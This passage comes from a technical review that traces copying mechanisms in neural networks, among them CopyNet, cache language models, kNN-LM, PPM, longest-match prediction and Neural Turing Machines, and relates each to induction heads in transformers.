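To test exact copying, Gu and colleagues made up 200 rules that rewrite one string of symbols as another. A rule might turn "a b **x** c d **y** e f" into "g h **x** m", where **x** and **y** stand for random strings of 1 to 15 symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000. They generated 200 instances of each rule, used half for training and half for testing, and counted an output as correct only if every symbol was right. They compared CopyNet with two encoder-decoders, one without attention and one with the attention mechanism of Bahdanau and colleagues.

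| What the rule does with its variables | No attention | Attention | CopyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops x | 100% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| Reproduces x | 3.3% | 69.4% | 93.7% |
| Reproduces x twice | 1.5% | 22.3% | 98.3% |
| Reproduces x, drops y | 2.9% | 40.7% | 68.2% |
| Reproduces x and y | 0.0% | 2.6% | 77.5% |

All the networks do well on rules with nothing to copy, so they can learn a rule's fixed symbols. When a rule requires copying a random string, the network without attention almost always gets part of the string wrong. The network with attention does better with one string but fails almost completely with two. CopyNet does much better than both on every rule that requires copying, and because the strings are random, it can't be guessing the next symbol from learned statistics.

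The test instances come from the same 200 rules as the training instances, so these results show that CopyNet can handle new strings but don't show that it can handle new rules. They also don't show that it needs to match the last output symbol, because once the decoder has found the start of **x**, it could track its position and move right at every step without looking anything up. A lookup is harder when a symbol occurs twice, but repeats are uncommon here. If each symbol is drawn independently, even a string of 15 symbols contains a repeat only about 10% of the time.

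A heat map of one output shows that copy mode dominates once the decoder enters the string, and generate mode dominates again once it leaves. The map confirms where the network copies but doesn't show how it finds the next symbol.

### Evidence from unknown words

Gu and colleagues present the location account as a hypothesis and say it is hard to verify directly. Their main evidence is that a trained CopyNet can copy fairly long runs of words outside its vocabulary.

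This is better evidence than it may seem, because all unknown words share one embedding. In a run of them, the encoder receives the same embedding for each word and its neighbours. A trace of the next or previous word then can't help the network find the next word to copy, so the network has to use location in some form. The built-in match still works because the program compares the words themselves.

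CopyNet's summarization results fit this. On short Chinese news posts from the social media site Sina Weibo, an attention network without copying scored lower with words than with characters (ROUGE-1 of 26.8 against 29.9), probably because so many names were missing from its vocabulary. CopyNet scored slightly higher with words (35.0 against 34.4), even though its vocabulary had only 10,000 words and the other network's had 50,000. In one example, CopyNet copied the name of a bankrupt company, Yuanjing Photoelectron, although neither word was in its vocabulary. The attention network's summary of the same post was mostly unknown-word markers.

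One dialogue experiment used 173 conversational patterns with slots filled by names, dates and similar phrases. When the test phrases came from the same pool as the training phrases, CopyNet gave exactly the expected reply 61.2% of the time, and the attention network 44.1%. With phrases that had never appeared in training, CopyNet fell to 50.5% and the attention network to 13.5%. CopyNet therefore depends much less than the attention network on having seen the words before.

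None of this shows that the selective read supplies the location. The networks that Gu and colleagues compared with CopyNet lack both the copy mode and the selective read, so the gains could come from either. The decoder's recurrent state could also track the location. Even if the network relies on location in a run of unknown words, it may use the easier clues from neighbouring words when they are available.

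### What an internal test would need

A first test is to set the selective read to zero in a trained CopyNet. If the model could still copy long phrases, its decoder would have to be tracking its position in the source text some other way.

A more specific test is to replace the selective read with the vector from another position. For example, after the network has copied the first of five unknown words, an experimenter could substitute the third word's vector. The embedding of the last copied word would stay the same, because all unknown words share it. If the location account is right, the network should output the fourth word instead of the second. Ordinary words would be less informative, because their vectors also contain traces of different neighbours.

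In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of intervention to a simpler system. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), the type of RNN in CopyNet's synthetic experiment, to repeat random sequences of up to nine symbols. These networks had no attention or copy mode, so they had to store the whole sequence in one hidden state. Networks of every size, from 48 to 1,024 units, repeated at least 95% of the sequences exactly.

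The researchers then replaced the parts of the hidden state that they thought stored particular symbols, and checked whether the output changed to match. In the networks with 1,024 units, each position had its own subspace, and the replacements worked essentially every time. With 256 units, replacing the representations of single symbols worked in only 18% of cases, but replacing those of pairs of neighbouring symbols worked in 97%. Neither method worked on the smallest networks, which stored symbols from different positions at different magnitudes.

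Csordás and colleagues suggest that a network could compare its current input with the first symbol of each stored pair and output the second. This would be match, shift and copy in a plain recurrent network, with the shift made when the pairs are stored. They point out that this method would fail on sequences with repeated symbols, which the networks also handled, so the networks must do something more. The result shows that near-perfect copying is compatible with several methods, but not which one CopyNet uses.

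### How CopyNet differs from an induction head

CopyNet's selective read searches only the source text, not the output the decoder has already written, so it can't continue a pattern that first appeared in that output. In a transformer language model, the prompt and the continuation form one sequence, and an induction head can search all of it.

CopyNet also needs special components, in which its designers specified what to look up, when to look it up and how to turn the result into an output word. Induction heads, as Muşat and colleagues emphasize, are ordinary attention heads that learn the mechanism in standard training. CopyNet has no stack of general-purpose heads that training could combine into such a mechanism.

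CopyNet's built-in match also accepts only identical words, whereas some induction heads in large models match words with similar meanings, even across languages. Exact matching makes CopyNet reliable on names it has never seen, but it prevents the selective read from supporting looser kinds of pattern completion.

Gu and colleagues designed the copy mode for rote repetition and relied on the network's representation of meaning for everything else. Language models seem to learn a related division in training, without anyone designing it. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that some induction heads copy individual tokens while others copy whole words, including words made of several tokens. With the token-level heads disabled, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

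### From single words to whole spans

In most later copying networks, the network no longer performs the shift itself. In the Sequential Copying Networks of Zhou and colleagues, copying a phrase takes three decisions: whether to copy, where the phrase starts and where it ends. A small recurrent network that takes the start into account helps choose the end. The probability of copying the phrase is the product of the three decisions' probabilities. The program then runs the copied words through the decoder to update its state before decoding continues.

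In the news summaries used for training, about 57.7% of the words came from the source sentence, and 28.1% were in copied phrases of two or more words. On a test set with names and numbers left intact, the network did modestly better on ROUGE-2 (overlap in pairs of words), scoring 24.93 against 24.41 for a model that copies single words and 24.18 for attention alone. It also did modestly better at generating questions from a text, scoring 13.02 for overlap with human-written questions against 12.18 for single-word copying. In one example it kept the full name "cheddi jagan" where the single-word model dropped "cheddi", but in another it ended a headline with the ill-fitting phrase "product exporting countries annually".

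Zhou and colleagues count CopyNet among the single-word methods because it makes a new decision at every word. But the single-word model they tested was a different one that had no selective read, so their results don't show that CopyNet's way of continuing a copied phrase was inadequate.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *CopyNext*, still copied word by word but made the step right an explicit operation. To mark "last year" as a date, their network points to "last" and then outputs a special symbol that tells the program to copy the next word. The network has to learn when to output this symbol, but it doesn't have to find the next position itself. On a task of finding names and other expressions nested inside one another, this method had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 86.7, compared with 83.5 for pointing to every word separately. Panthaplackel, Allamanis and Brockschmidt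 (2020), in *Copy that! Editing Sequences by Copying Spans*, trained a decoder for editing text to prefer long spans, so that it could insert two words into a sentence by copying the long stretches around them.

A network can use a phrase's start and end, or a command to copy the next word, to reproduce the phrase without looking up the word it has just written. These designs made copying more dependable, but they work less like an induction head, which repeats its match at every token.

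Godey and Artzi (2026) write in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that pointers largely fell out of favour as transformers took over, because self-attention can already retrieve any earlier token. They nevertheless added pointers back to transformers. One version used CopyNet's shared softmax without the selective read and lowered the perplexity of a 135-million-parameter model from 16.34 to 15.88. So the shared softmax is useful without the selective read, at least when a transformer's attention layers can find the successor.

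Godey and Artzi's preferred design, which has a gate and performed about as well, also changed what the rest of the network learned. On repeated random sequences, 1.7-billion-parameter models had 4 induction heads with the pointer and 13 to 15 without it, although the models with the pointer copied better. Godey and Artzi conclude that the pointer takes over copying that ordinary models spread across many heads. The pointer still has to select a token based on what came before that token, so it can probably replace an induction head but not the previous-token head.

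## Cache language models and longest-match prediction

Pointer networks and CopyNet learn during training where to copy from. Speech-recognition researchers had an older method that needed hardly any training. They kept a list of recent words, called a cache, and made the language model give those words a higher probability.

### Caches of words and word pairs

A speech recognizer often finds several words that fit the sound, and it uses a language model to choose among them. Kuhn (1988), in *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words*, hypothesized that people use words in bursts. His program kept a cache of the last 200 words for each part of speech, took a word's share of its cache as its cache probability, and mixed this with a probability from fixed statistics. In a preliminary test, 25.8% of common nouns were already in the noun cache when they came up. Giving the cache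 a weight of 0.2 multiplied the estimated probability of nouns by 2.3 on average.

A unigram cache, which counts single words, copies without matching or shifting. After one mention of "Mrs Dursley", it makes "Dursley" more likely at every later position, whether or not the previous word is "Mrs".

At IBM, Jelinek, Merialdo and colleagues (1991), in *A Dynamic Language Model for Speech Recognition*, added the two missing steps. Their cache also counted pairs and triples of neighbouring words in the recent text:

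p_cache(w) = a × f(w) + b × f(w after the last word) + c × f(w after the last two words)

The function f is a frequency in the recent text, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. The middle term is the induction rule. If A has occurred once before and B followed it, the frequency of B after A is 1. If two different words have each followed A once, both get 0.5, almost the same as the 0.495 that the toy induction head gives them. The program counts each word under the word before it, so this is a shift at storage. The count depends only on which words are identical, so it would work equally well on random words.

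On seven dictated insurance documents, the fixed model had a perplexity of 262. A unigram cache lowered this to 230, and the full cache lowered it to 202, or to 190 with more weight on the middle term. The researchers picked these weights by hand. In a separate test on dictated messages, the full cache reduced recognition errors by an average of 10%, but it was only very slightly better than the unigram cache. So knowing what had followed a word improved the predictions, but most of the reduction in recognition errors came from knowing which words were recent.

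### The neural cache

A table of word pairs can't recognize that two different phrases lead to the same continuation. The neural cache of Grave and colleagues replaces the preceding word with the hidden state of a trained LSTM. After reading word x_i, the LSTM has a state h_i, which it uses to predict the next word. The cache stores h_i together with the word that actually came next, x_(i+1). At a later position *t*, it compares the present state with all the stored ones:

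p_cache(w) = sum of e^(θ h_t·h_i) over the earlier positions *i* where x_(i+1) is *w* / sum of e^(θ h_t·h_i) over all earlier positions *i*

p(w) = (1 − λ) × p_vocab(w) + λ × p_cache(w)

The parameter θ sets how much more weight the cache gives to close matches, and λ is the weight of the cache in the final prediction. Grave and colleagues chose both on held-out text and trained nothing else, so they could add the cache to any pretrained model. When θ is zero, every stored word counts equally, and the neural cache becomes a unigram cache.

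The first formula is the attention calculation from transformers, with h_t as the query, h_i as the key and x_(i+1) as the value. It includes all three steps of an induction head. The dot product does the matching, and adding the weight to the stored word's probability does the copying. The shift again happens at storage, as the subscripts show. The program stores word *i* + 1 with the state from position *i*, which does the job of a previous-token head in a transformer.

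Suppose each state in "a b c a" is a one-hot vector for the current word. The cache then holds *b* under a, *c* under b, and *a* under c, and the current state is a. With θ at 5, *b* gets 148.4 / (148.4 + 2), or about 0.987 of the probability. This is slightly more than the toy induction head gave it, because the cache has one fewer position to search.

Grave and colleagues measured perplexity with and without the cache:

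| Test text | LSTM alone | With neural cache |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 82.3 | 72.1 |
| WikiText-2, 100 words cached | 99.3 | 81.6 |
| WikiText-2, 2,000 words cached | 99.3 | 68.9 |
| WikiText-103, 2,000 words cached | 48.7 | 40.8 |
| LAMBADA, development set | 4,088 | 138 |
| LAMBADA, control set | 94 | 129 |

WikiText-103 has the same test articles as WikiText-2 but about fifty times as much training text. With 100 words cached, the neural cache did almost as well on WikiText-2 as the pointer sentinel model, which has a trained pointer and reached a perplexity of 80.8. So an LSTM trained only to predict the next word produces states good enough for the lookup. The matching also adds information beyond which words are recent, because the neural cache kept improving with larger caches after a unigram cache had stopped.

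The LAMBADA result is less impressive than it looks, because almost any method that favours earlier words will help. The task is to predict the last word of a passage from a novel, and the dataset contains passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence. In more than 83% of the development passages, that word also appears earlier in the passage. Adding a cache had already lowered the perplexity of a simple 5-gram model from 3,125 to 768.

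In the control set, where only 14% of the passages contain the answer, the cache made predictions worse. Its weight λ is the same for every word, so it takes probability away from the LSTM even when nothing in the cache is a good match. *Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models* (2021) criticizes later retrieval models for using the same fixed weight. When nothing matches, the pointer model can put its attention on a sentinel and an induction head can attend to the first token, but the neural cache has no equivalent. Grave and colleagues suggested making λ depend on the LSTM's state, which would let the model rely less on the cache in such cases.

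### Matching predictions instead of tokens

Grave and colleagues distinguish their neural cache from the pointer sentinel model by what the hidden state h_i represents. In the pointer sentinel model, h_i represents the word the LSTM has just read, so a match on h_i gives weight to word *i*. In the neural cache, h_i represents the next word, so a match gives weight to word *i* + 1. The neural cache can compare the current state with stored states without a learned transformation, because each state represents the word that follows it.

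The cache compares the LSTM's current state with its earlier states, rather than searching for an earlier occurrence of the current word. Training shaped those states to predict what comes next. For example, suppose a text mentions "Mr Dursley" and later "Mrs Potter", and then reaches "Mr" again. If the LSTM predicts a surname equally after "Mr" and "Mrs", its states after those two words may be very similar, and the cache may give "Dursley" and "Potter" about the same weight, whereas an induction head that matches exact tokens would predict "Dursley".

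Judging by its formula, the cache should also work on a repeated sequence of random tokens, the standard test for an induction head, though Grave and colleagues tested it only on ordinary text. A few words into the repetition, the LSTM has just read the same words as it did the first time. It computes its state from those words, so the state should be close to the earlier one even if the words make no sense together. The cache would then find the right next word.

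The cache would probably be less reliable at the start of the repetition, or when a single A recurs among unrelated words. The hidden states at the two occurrences then have only the current word in common, and the LSTM can predict well without keeping that word's exact identity if another word usually leads to the same continuations. The dot product can also score an unusually long vector higher than an exact match. The cache would therefore probably pass the usual test, mainly because several words in a row are the same, but it would be weaker than an induction head on one isolated repetition.

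The difference is partly one of degree, because some induction heads in large models also match tokens that are only similar in meaning. But those heads learn what to match during training, whereas researchers designed the neural cache's lookup and the LSTM learned only the states. Nobody seems to have examined whether a particular match came from the current word, from the words before it or from the expected continuation.

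### Nearest-neighbour language models

The stored pairs can also come from much older text. Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017), in *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, kept every pair the model had ever produced and searched them for the nearest states, typically 1,024. They trained an LSTM on news from 2007 and tested it on news from 2011, with the sentences shuffled so that neighbouring sentences were rarely related. A cache of recent words lowered perplexity only from 268.8 to 265.2, while the unbounded cache lowered it to 214.3.

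In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a transformer and its own training data. Their nearest-neighbour language model, kNN-LM, stores a vector for each of the 103 million positions in the WikiText-103 training set, along with the word that came next. To make a prediction, it retrieves the 1,024 stored vectors nearest to the current context's vector and weights the word stored with each by e^(−d), where d is the squared distance between the two vectors. It then mixes the result with the transformer's own prediction, as the neural cache does. Perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training.

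The model uses the same match, shift and copy steps, but finds the earlier occurrence in the training data instead of the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, a passage about a New Zealand rugby tour ends with "a significant impact on the". Several stored passages contain "impact on the", followed by "district", "game" or "development". The model gives 99.8% of the weight to "development", from a sentence about the same tour. A rule that matched only the last three words could not have chosen between them. Adding a model based on short word sequences to the transformer improved perplexity by only about 0.2 points, so nearly all of the gain depended on the learned measure of similarity.

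Khandelwal and colleagues also compared several vectors from the transformer's last layer as keys. Validation perplexity was 17.96 without retrieval, 17.07 with the layer's output, from which the model makes its prediction, and 16.06 with the input to the layer's final feedforward network. They suggest that the feedforward network works more on the prediction, while the attention before it represents the input. If they are right, the best key describes the context more than it forecasts the next word. The neural cache's predictive states were then convenient to use with an already trained LSTM, but may not have been the best keys for matching.

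They also tried the original neural cache on the transformer, where it reduced perplexity on WikiText-103 by only about 2%, from 18.65 to 18.27, compared with about 16% for the LSTM that Grave and colleagues had used. Khandelwal and colleagues thought this was "perhaps because self-attentive language models can learn to perform such queries". Two years later, Elhage and colleagues described attention heads that perform such queries.

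Both models learned from the same 103 million words, so the amount of training text doesn't explain the difference. But the transformer was already much better, so any addition had less room to improve it. The comparison is consistent with transformers having learned their own cache, and later work on induction heads makes that explanation more likely, but Khandelwal and colleagues didn't look for such a cache inside the network.

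### Prediction by partial matching

Data compression also depends on prediction, because a compressor can give short codes to symbols it expects and long codes to symbols it doesn't. A long context usually predicts the next symbol better than a short one, but most long contexts don't occur even once until the compressor has seen much more text. In 1984, Cleary and Witten published prediction by partial matching (PPM). An earlier report version, *Data Compression Using Adaptive Coding and Partial String Matching*, presents it as a way to use long contexts without waiting for most of them to occur.

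PPM counts which symbols have followed every context seen so far, up to a maximum length. It starts with the longest context that matches the most recent symbols. If the next symbol has never followed that context, the compressor sends an escape code and tries a shorter context.

Lecture notes from NYU illustrate PPM with the text "this_is_th" and contexts of up to two characters. The last two characters, "th", occurred once before and were followed by "i", so PPM predicts "i" again. If the next character is "e" instead, the compressor escapes to the context "h", which has also been followed only by "i". It then escapes to the counts of single characters, which don't include "e" either, so it uses a default code for new characters.

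Like the IBM cache, PPM counts each symbol under the symbols that preceded it, so the shift from a context to the symbol that follows it happens at storage. Cleary and Witten reported that PPM could encode English text in as little as 2.2 bits per character, compared with about 4.7 for a model that ignores context.

Later compressors mix the predictions of several models. Mahoney (2005), in *Adaptive Weighing of Context Models for Lossless Data Compression*, weighted the predictions of models whose contexts could be any function of the earlier text, not only the last few symbols. Compressors of this kind can include a match model, which uses a hash table to find the last place where a long stretch of recent symbols, often eight, occurred before. It predicts whatever came next there, with more confidence when the match is longer. This is very close to induction, but such a match model doesn't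 respond when only one token repeats.

### The longest match, step by step

Two mathematicians stated the rule in its purest form. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1992), in *A Pseudorandom Sequence*, called it method M. Given the symbols x_1 to x_n, it predicts the next one as follows:

1. Find the longest stretch at the end of the sequence that also occurs earlier.
2. If it occurs earlier more than once, take the most recent of those occurrences. Call its distance back from the end *i*, so that it finishes at position *n* − *i*.
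3. Predict the symbol at position *n* − *i* + 1.

In the following 15-symbol text, the last three symbols are "xab":

x a b c y a b d z a b d x a b

The same three symbols also occur at positions 1 to 3. The match can't be extended further back, because a "d" precedes the final "xab" and nothing precedes the first one. The distance *i* is therefore 12, and the method predicts the symbol at position 15 − 12 + 1 = 4, which is *c*.

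The method applies the shift when it reads, by finding the earlier occurrence and then adding one to its position, as the pointer-arithmetic route in GPT-2 does. PPM would also predict *c* if it allowed contexts of three symbols. If it were limited to two, it would match "ab", which has preceded *c* once and *d* twice, so it would give *d* a higher probability. An induction head that matches only the last token, b, would also favor *d*.

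Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski admitted that the method may look naive, but said that more or less refined versions of it are "used by all learning organisms". They gave no evidence for this. What interested them was a sequence of 0s and 1s on which the method always fails. It begins with 0, and each new digit is the opposite of the one the method predicts:

0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 …

After the first five digits, for example, the longest match is "01", which also occurs at the start. A 0 followed it there, so the method predicts 0 and the sequence continues with 1. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved that every finite string of 0s and 1s appears somewhere in this sequence. Roughly, whenever a stretch recurs and the method predicts the same continuation as before, the sequence continues with the other digit, so every continuation eventually appears. They left open whether half of the digits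 are 1s in the long run.

### Why one match is not enough

Method M is not a universal predictor, although some researchers conjectured that it was. A universal predictor's error rate approaches the lowest possible without advance knowledge of the source. *A Universal Predictor Based on Pattern Matching* (Jacquet, Szpankowski and Apostol, 2002) cites an earlier proof by Jacquet that the method falls short of this. When symbols are independent of one another, the method predicts each symbol as often as it occurs.

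If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the best strategy is always to predict heads, which is wrong 10% of the time. Method M repeats the outcome of some earlier toss, so it predicts tails about 10% of the time and is wrong on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of tosses. A longer record doesn't help, because the method still copies a single earlier toss.

Jacquet and colleagues changed the rule to draw on more earlier occurrences. Their predictor finds the longest match and keeps a fixed fraction of it, rounded up to a whole number of symbols. It then finds every earlier occurrence of this shorter stretch and predicts the symbol that followed most often. With a fraction of 0.6, the longest match in the 15-symbol text shrinks from "xab" to "ab". The earlier occurrences of "ab" were followed by *c*, *d* and *d*, so the prediction changes from *c* to *d*.

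In a long text, the longest match typically has only a few earlier occurrences, while shorter matches keep accumulating as the text grows. Jacquet and colleagues proved that for fractions above one half, the predictor's error rate approaches the best possible one. The proof covers sources in which parts of the sequence become nearly independent quickly enough as the distance between them increases. They also showed how to find the matches efficiently with a suffix tree, a data structure that indexes every ending of the text.

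An induction head is closer to this predictor than to method M, because its softmax spreads attention over all the matches instead of choosing the most recent one. Unlike this predictor, it outputs a weight for each candidate instead of the winner of a vote.

### Induction heads as n-gram predictors

The IBM cache and PPM both belong to a family of n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short sequences. In the most direct comparison so far, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that an induction circuit can perform the same kind of prediction. They built a two-layer attention-only transformer by hand. In its first layer, *k* heads write the *k* preceding tokens into each position. This extends the previous-token head to a longer context. In the second layer, one head compares the last *k* tokens of the text with the *k* tokens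 before each earlier position:

weight on position *s* = e^(β × number of matching tokens before *s*) / sum of the same over all positions

The head then predicts each token in proportion to the weight on the positions that hold it. For the 15-symbol text and *k* = 3, the *c* at position 4 has three matching tokens before it, each *d* has two, and nine other positions have none. The weights on *c* and *d* are in the ratio e^(3β) to 2e^(2β), so *c* wins if e^β is more than 2, which means β is more than about 0.69. A large β therefore gives the same answer as method M here. If β is between about 0.2 and 0.69, *d* wins, as it does in the vote. If β is smaller still, the matches hardly matter, and *a* and *b* win because each holds three of the nine positions without a match.

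D'Angelo and colleagues relate this to Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, which mixes the predictions of short and long contexts with fixed weights. The transformer's mixing weights instead depend on how many matches the text contains. The transformer also counts matches with gaps, such as "x" followed by any symbol and then "b". The IBM cache of 1991 already applied Jelinek–Mercer smoothing to recent text, so it resembles the induction circuit more closely than one might expect from the comparison with general n-gram models.

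The paper doesn't discuss the neural cache, but its formula is nearly the same as the cache's. If each hidden state stored the last *k* words as one-hot vectors in separate slots, the dot product of two states would be the number of matching slots. The neural cache would then assign exactly these weights, with θ in place of β, except at the first few positions of the text. The main difference is that an LSTM's states can store anything that helps it predict, while the transformer here stores exact tokens.

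D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random sequences over five tokens, in which the two preceding tokens determine the probabilities of the next. The trained models, including ordinary ones with MLP layers, developed the same arrangement, in which heads that copy the last two tokens are followed by a head that compares them. In one set of tasks, the probabilities following each pair of tokens were unrelated to those following other pairs, so partial matches carried no information about the next token. Models with a special token at the start of the text then attended only to full matches and to that token. The attention on the start token works like adding a small constant to every count, which prevents overconfident predictions after one or two examples.

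In another set of tasks, pairs with the same last token tended to have similar continuations. On these tasks, the trained models also attended to partial matches, and gave more weight to a match on the last token than to a match on the token before it. Jelinek and colleagues had chosen the equivalent weights for their cache by hand.

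## Neural Turing Machines and later memory networks

In the neural cache and PPM, designers specified both what to look up and what to do with the result. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), at Google DeepMind, instead built a network with a separate memory and let training determine how the network used it. In *Neural Turing Machines*, they gave the network a list of items followed by one item from the list, and trained it to output the item that had followed it in the list. They then examined the memory and described a procedure very similar to an induction head's, seven years before Elhage and colleagues described the circuit.

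### A network with a memory

A Neural Turing Machine (NTM) consists of a neural network, called the controller, and a memory matrix. The controller is either an LSTM or a feedforward network, which has no recurrent state of its own. Each row of the matrix holds one vector, and in the experiments there were 128 rows of 20 numbers. The name refers to Alan Turing's theoretical computer, which reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape.

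The controller uses the memory through read and write heads. A head does not pick a single row. It gives each row *i* a weight w(i), with all the weights adding up to one, and reads the weighted sum of the rows, as an attention head does with its values. A write head first erases and then adds:

new M(i) = M(i) × (1 − w(i)e) + w(i)a

The controller outputs the erase vector *e* and the add vector *a*, and the multiplication is entry by entry. A row with weight zero is unchanged. Because small changes in the weights cause small changes in the result, gradient descent can train the controller to use the memory.

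A head sets its weights in four steps:

1. The controller outputs a key *k* and a strength β. The head compares the key with each row by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and a softmax gives the weights w_c(i) = e^(β cos(k, M(i))) / sum of the same over all rows.
2. A gate *g* between 0 and 1 mixes these weights with the head's previous ones: w_g = g × w_c + (1 − g) × w_previous.
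3. The controller outputs a weight s for each allowed move, such as −1, 0 or +1, and the head moves its focus accordingly: w_s(i) = sum of w_g(j) × s(i − j) over all rows *j*. A move past the last row leads back to the first.
4. The head raises each weight to a power γ of at least 1 and rescales the results to add up to one. This sharpens a focus that the move has blurred.

Suppose four rows hold a, b, c and d as one-hot vectors, and the controller searches for a, with β = 5 and *g* = 1. It gives a shift of +1 a weight of 0.9 and a shift of 0 a weight of 0.1, and sets γ to 3.

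| Row | Contents | After content lookup | After the shift | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.980 | 0.104 | 0.002 |
| 2 | b | 0.007 | 0.883 | 0.998 |
| 3 | c | 0.007 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |
| 4 | d | 0.007 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |

The head has searched for *a* and read *b*. Graves and colleagues note that a head can also use the content lookup without a shift, or ignore the lookup and keep moving from its previous location.

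The NTM has a built-in shift operation, whereas CopyNet has to learn how to add one to a location. But the NTM's controller still has to learn during training to search for the current item and then move forward by one.

Graves and colleagues note that content lookup is in principle more general than addressing by location, since a row could contain its own address. GPT-2's position embeddings can serve as such addresses, and the model's pointer-arithmetic route appears to use them this way. In the NTM experiments, however, a built-in shift operation was essential for some kinds of generalization.

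For the copying task, the researchers trained NTMs to reproduce lists of up to 20 random eight-bit vectors. The NTMs could then copy much longer lists with few mistakes, while an LSTM without external memory rapidly got worse beyond 20. From inspecting the NTM, the researchers concluded that it wrote the vectors to successive rows, used content lookup to return to the first, and then moved forward one row at a time. It received no input while producing the copy, so it had no current item to match. On a list of 120 vectors, it duplicated one vector and output every later one a place late. This is the sort of mistake to expect from a head that keeps its place by stepping along the memory.

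### The associative recall task

Associative recall also requires a match. Graves and colleagues chose the task to test whether the network could handle indirection, in which one piece of data points to another. Each item consisted of three random six-bit vectors, with a delimiter symbol on either side. During training, the network received two to six items, then a different delimiter and one of the items again. It had to output the three vectors of the item that had followed it in the list.

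There are 2^18, or 262,144, possible items, so guessing from learned statistics cannot work, and a list almost never repeats an item. The probability of a repeat in a six-item list is about 0.006%. The task therefore tests whether the network can find a unique match and its successor, but not how it chooses among several matches, a problem that arises constantly in ordinary text.

The NTM reached nearly zero error within about 30,000 training episodes, while the LSTM had still not reached zero after a million. A lack of parameters is unlikely to explain the LSTM's failure, because it had about 1.34 million, compared with 70,330 for the NTM with an LSTM controller and 146,845 for the NTM with a feedforward controller.

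The NTM with a feedforward controller was also nearly perfect on lists of up to 12 items, twice the longest it had seen in training. With 15 items, its average loss was still below 1 bit per sequence, compared with 18 bits for blind guessing, one for each random bit in the answer. A procedure tied to particular list positions would be unlikely to extend this far, so this suggests that the network had learned a general way of finding the next item.

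### What the researchers found in the memory

To find out how an NTM did this, Graves and colleagues examined one with an LSTM controller and a single head. They displayed what it read and wrote during one test episode. The query was the second item on the list, and the network correctly output the third.

The network seemed at first to have jumped straight to the right answer, because while producing its output it read the three neighbouring rows that held the vectors of item 3 without first reading item 2. The record of its writes shows how it could do this. It had written to memory when it received the delimiters between items as well as the items themselves, and it had added a different vector at each delimiter.

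The researchers concluded that this extra vector was a compressed code for the item that had just ended. If 2a, 2b and 2c are the vectors of item 2, the relevant rows contain:

2a 2b 2c [code for 2] 3a 3b 3c [code for 3]

When item 2 appears as the query, the controller recomputes the item's code and uses it as a key. The content lookup finds the row with the matching code, and a shift of one moves the focus to 3a. The network then reads 3b and 3c from the next two rows. Graves and colleagues report that the key corresponded to the vector written at the delimiter and the head shifted the resulting weights by one.

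In this procedure, the NTM finds an item by its content, shifts to the item that follows, and outputs it. The following item can be random. Because the NTM shifts when it reads, it is more like the pointer-arithmetic route in GPT-2 than the usual two-head circuit.

The compressed code also partly resembles the previous-token head, because at each delimiter the network stores information about the vectors just before it. If the network had put the code for item 2 in the same row as 3a, the lookup would have landed directly on the successor, and the shift would have happened at storage. Because the code has its own row, the network still has to move forward by one.

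Unlike a language model, the NTM receives delimiters that mark where each item ends and a special one that signals the query, and it is trained only on this task. The result shows that gradient descent can learn to match, shift and copy when the task requires it and the memory provides a shift operation, but not that training on ordinary text would have been enough.

Graves and colleagues looked inside a trained network, which nobody seems to have done for the same purpose with the pointer sentinel model or CopyNet. But they published details of only one episode, described the rest as "further analysis of the memory", and did not report how often the network followed the procedure. They also did not disable any part of the network to see whether recall failed.

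The network with nearly perfect recall at 12 items had a feedforward controller and four heads, and was not the one they examined. An LSTM can keep an item's three vectors in its hidden state while it computes the code, but a feedforward controller must recover them from memory. It could have used its additional heads to do this and followed the same procedure, or it could have found a different one.

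Their explanation makes testable predictions. If an experimenter swapped the codes for items 2 and 4 after the network had written them, a query for item 2 should lead to item 5 instead of item 3. Setting the shift to zero should make the head read the code itself. The Redwood group used tests of this kind to estimate how much of an induction head's effect the simple rule explains. There is no comparable estimate for the NTM explanation, although the match between the key and the stored code is good evidence for it in the episode the researchers displayed.

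### Counting what followed each context

The same paper includes a task closer to language modelling. The network reads 200 bits, one at a time, and predicts each next bit. The preceding five bits determine the probability that the next one is a 1. For every sequence, the researchers drew a new random probability for each of the 32 possible five-bit contexts, so the network cannot memorize the probabilities during training and has to estimate them from the sequence.

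If a context has occurred before and was followed by a 1 on N₁ occasions and by a 0 on N₀ occasions, the best estimate is:

probability of 1 = (N₁ + ½) / (N₁ + N₀ + 1)

For example, if "00010" has occurred four times and a 1 has followed it three times, the estimate is 3.5 / 5, or 0.7. A 200-bit sequence averages only about six observations per context, so the added halves change the estimates considerably.

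The NTM did slightly but significantly better than an LSTM but never quite reached the optimum. When a context recurred, its read head returned to the same row. At the next time step, after the network had received the following bit, its write head changed that row. The vectors it added after a 1 were strongly anti-correlated with those it added after a 0. Graves and colleagues took this as a sign that the row kept a count of the two outcomes, spread over several numbers. The writes also became weaker as a context recurred, so the row may have held the proportion of 1s instead of separate totals.

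One of the network's errors supports this interpretation. It made a clearly wrong prediction after the context "01101", and the memory record suggests that it had accessed the row for "01111" instead. A network that looks up a count for each context should make this kind of mistake when it confuses two similar contexts.

If the interpretation is right, the memory works like the tables in PPM and the IBM cache. The network stores what it learns from each bit under the context that preceded that bit. This is a shift at storage, and it comes from the delay of one time step between reading a row and writing to it. So the same architecture seems to have learned to shift at reading for associative recall and at storage for counting.

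### Statistical induction heads

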